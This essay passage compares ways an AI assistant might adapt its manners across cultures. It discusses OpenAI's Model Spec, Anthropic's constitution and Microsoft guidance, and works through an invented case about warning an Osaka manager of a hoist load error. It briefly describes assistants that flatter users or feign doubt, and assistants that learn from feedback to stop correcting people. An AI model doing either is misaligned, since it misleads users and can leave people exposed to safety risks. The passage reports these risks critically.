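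The human figure of 37.9 is hard to match, because it includes personal differences that no description of age, class and country could predict. The drop from each model's starting point is better evidence. But Zhang and colleagues trained on only 280 people, and larger models with more data might drop less.

Both papers measure stated values, so we can only infer how their findings apply to conduct. The same thing could plausibly happen with manners. An assistant told only that its user is Japanese might hint at every problem, even to a user who hates hints. A model trained on the manners of 14 countries might end up with one bland style for all of them. Researchers could test this by repeating both experiments with replies to a colleague's mistake instead of survey answers.

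### What developers have written down

Developers also set alignment targets in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version set a default conversational style, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In August 2026, the Spec still included guidance to keep voice-mode replies brief and conversational. On 29 October, OpenAI removed most of this guidance and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

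OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". OpenAI deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec covers local custom under the value of care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). 日本時事新聞 adds that care extends beyond the user to people who appear in the work or rely on it. When the norms allow several reasonable approaches and the user is likely to want to compare them, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs.

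OpenAI is firmer about candour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Users can ask it to argue for one side, but it should not assume from their apparent opinions that they want this.

OpenAI ranks instructions by source. It sets the outer limits, developers work within them, and users direct the model within whatever the developers allow. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context never override explicit instructions from the same level or above. The model also should not treat a single request as a lasting preference.

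The Spec also limits how far a model may go in guessing what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that makes such guesses privately "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception, rather than refuse or simply place the order.

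This approach protects a user from being stereotyped by nationality, as long as she can say what she prefers. She can ask for shorter replies or less flattery, but if a voice assistant's American-style pauses give her only a vague sense that it is rude, she can't ask it to change them. Until she says something, the model's manner comes from its training data and the people who rated its answers. By removing the style rules, OpenAI may have made that manner less visible but no more neutral.

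Mowshowitz objects instead that OpenAI also dropped instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious", which he argues were more than matters of style. He adds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. OpenAI itself says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec is a better guide to how the company wants its models to behave than to how they currently behave.

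Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which he sees as principles and rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping the same underlying values. It wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but doesn't list local customs to follow. On candour, it asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and to avoid even white lies. On deference, it asks Claude to say when a plan seems mistaken and then respect the decision of the person in charge.

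A ban on white lies need not rule out customs such as taarof. When an Iranian passenger and driver both know that "be my guest" is a ritual phrase, it deceives neither of them. The same words could mislead a tourist, so an assistant has to consider whether its user will recognise the ritual.

Microsoft gives local custom the most direct support. In its AI design guideline *Match relevant social norms*, it asks designers to deliver a system "in a way that users would expect", given their social and cultural context. Its example is an informal tone, which may seem friendly in the United States but impolite in more formal cultures. Microsoft also recommends diverse teams, data and research participants to help designers notice their blind spots. To follow the guideline, designers need to know what users expect from an AI, but norms for human-AI interaction are still poorly documented.

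### Telling a senior user about a serious error

An invented case shows where these approaches differ. Mr Mori, 64, runs a warehouse company in Osaka. He asks an assistant to polish a notice telling staff that a new hoist can lift 2,000 kg, but the manufacturer's sheet he attached gives the limit as 200 kg. He plans to send the notice within the hour, and somebody could be killed if the staff believe the notice.

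Before Mr Mori sends the notice, the assistant must make sure he understands that the figure conflicts with the sheet and that the difference is dangerous. The manner can vary. The assistant can apologise or not, put the problem as a question or a statement, and thank him for the draft first or go straight to the number. If he is working in a document that his staff can see, it can also tell him privately, as long as he sees the message in time.

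| Approach | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Follow local custom | Thank you for preparing this so carefully. I am sorry to trouble you, but could you confirm the load limit before it goes out? The manufacturer's sheet gives 200 kg, not 2,000 kg, and a heavier load could be dangerous. |
| Follow the individual, who has asked for short and frank comments | Don't send this yet. The limit is 200 kg, not 2,000 kg, according to the sheet. An overloaded hoist could kill someone. |
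| Keep one manner everywhere | The load limit looks wrong. The sheet gives 200 kg, but the notice says 2,000 kg, which could get someone hurt. Please correct it before sending. |
| Let the norm emerge in use | Starts with a courteous, plain correction and changes the wording as he responds over time |

All three written replies fulfil the duty. A reply that only suggested checking the figures again would not, because Mr Mori could read it and still send the notice.

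The assistant's manner can affect whether it fulfils its duty to warn, because some people will miss a hint that others find clear. A colleague who shared Mr Mori's habits might only need to say that the limit seemed rather generous. The assistant can't be sure that he will take such a remark as a warning, especially from a machine, so it should state both figures, however gently it begins. It also shouldn't feign doubt, which some of the indirect replies in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* did. The assistant can say that the sheet might belong to a different hoist if that is a real possibility, but pretending to be unsure would make the warning easier to ignore.

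**Local custom** is a reasonable starting point when the assistant knows little else. A polite opening takes a few seconds and may make Mr Mori more willing to listen. But PACT's human study and the work on profiles both suggest that his country is weak evidence of his own preferences. It is also unclear which custom applies. He may expect deference from a young employee but not from software, or he may run a company where everybody speaks bluntly about safety. The formal version at least does little harm if the guess is wrong.

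**Following the individual** solves that problem once he has said what he wants. The CARESSES robots similarly replaced an estimate about a culture with a resident's own answer. This works less well when the assistant has to infer the preference. One curt message may mean that he likes curt messages or that he was in a hurry. A preference can also affect more than manner. If Mr Mori said he disliked being contradicted, the assistant could word the correction more gently, but it shouldn't withhold it, because his staff would bear a risk they never agreed to.

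Using **one manner everywhere** has more advantages than its critics acknowledge. The assistant doesn't need to guess anyone's nationality, developers can test one style thoroughly, and nobody gets a vaguer safety warning because of where they live. It would also match what most American respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey said they wanted, though not what most Chinese respondents said. But any single manner suits some people better than others. If it comes mostly from English-language training data, users elsewhere have to put up with manners that are foreign to them every day.

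**Letting the norm emerge** fits the idea of bidirectional alignment. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues argue that AI systems should adapt to people, and that people also need to understand and adjust to AI systems. Mr Mori might learn that the assistant's plain wording is not an insult, while the assistant learns that he likes a word of thanks first. They could arrive at a norm that isn't found between two Japanese colleagues or two American ones, and that no survey or recording of human conversation could have supplied in advance.

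This process needs time and feedback, but serious errors provide little of either. Mr Mori may make one such mistake in a year, and an assistant that learned like the models in NormGym would have to offend him before it improved. Adaptation can also be lopsided. If users adjust because they have no alternative while the assistant barely changes, the result may look like a shared norm.

A worse danger is that an assistant that adjusts to people's reactions may learn to stop correcting them, because people rarely enjoy hearing that they are wrong. Developers can prevent this by letting feedback change how the assistant words a correction, but not whether it makes one.

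The same division applies to developers' instructions. The company that supplies Mr Mori's assistant can reasonably require formal language or a particular greeting. But an instruction never to contradict a client would conflict with the Spec's values of honesty and minimising harm, and with Anthropic's rule against dishonest diplomacy.

The most defensible order for deciding an AI system's manner is probably to follow the user's explicit requests first, then the preferences he has shown over many conversations, and then local custom. OpenAI also ranks explicit instructions above inferred preferences. This order does not apply to the system's duty to warn the user.

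Developers could check the two parts separately. They could first show each reply to managers in Osaka and ask what they would do next. If any would still send the notice, the reply fails, however polite it is. The managers could then choose which of the remaining replies they would prefer to receive from an assistant. They would probably disagree, and the developers should report how much.
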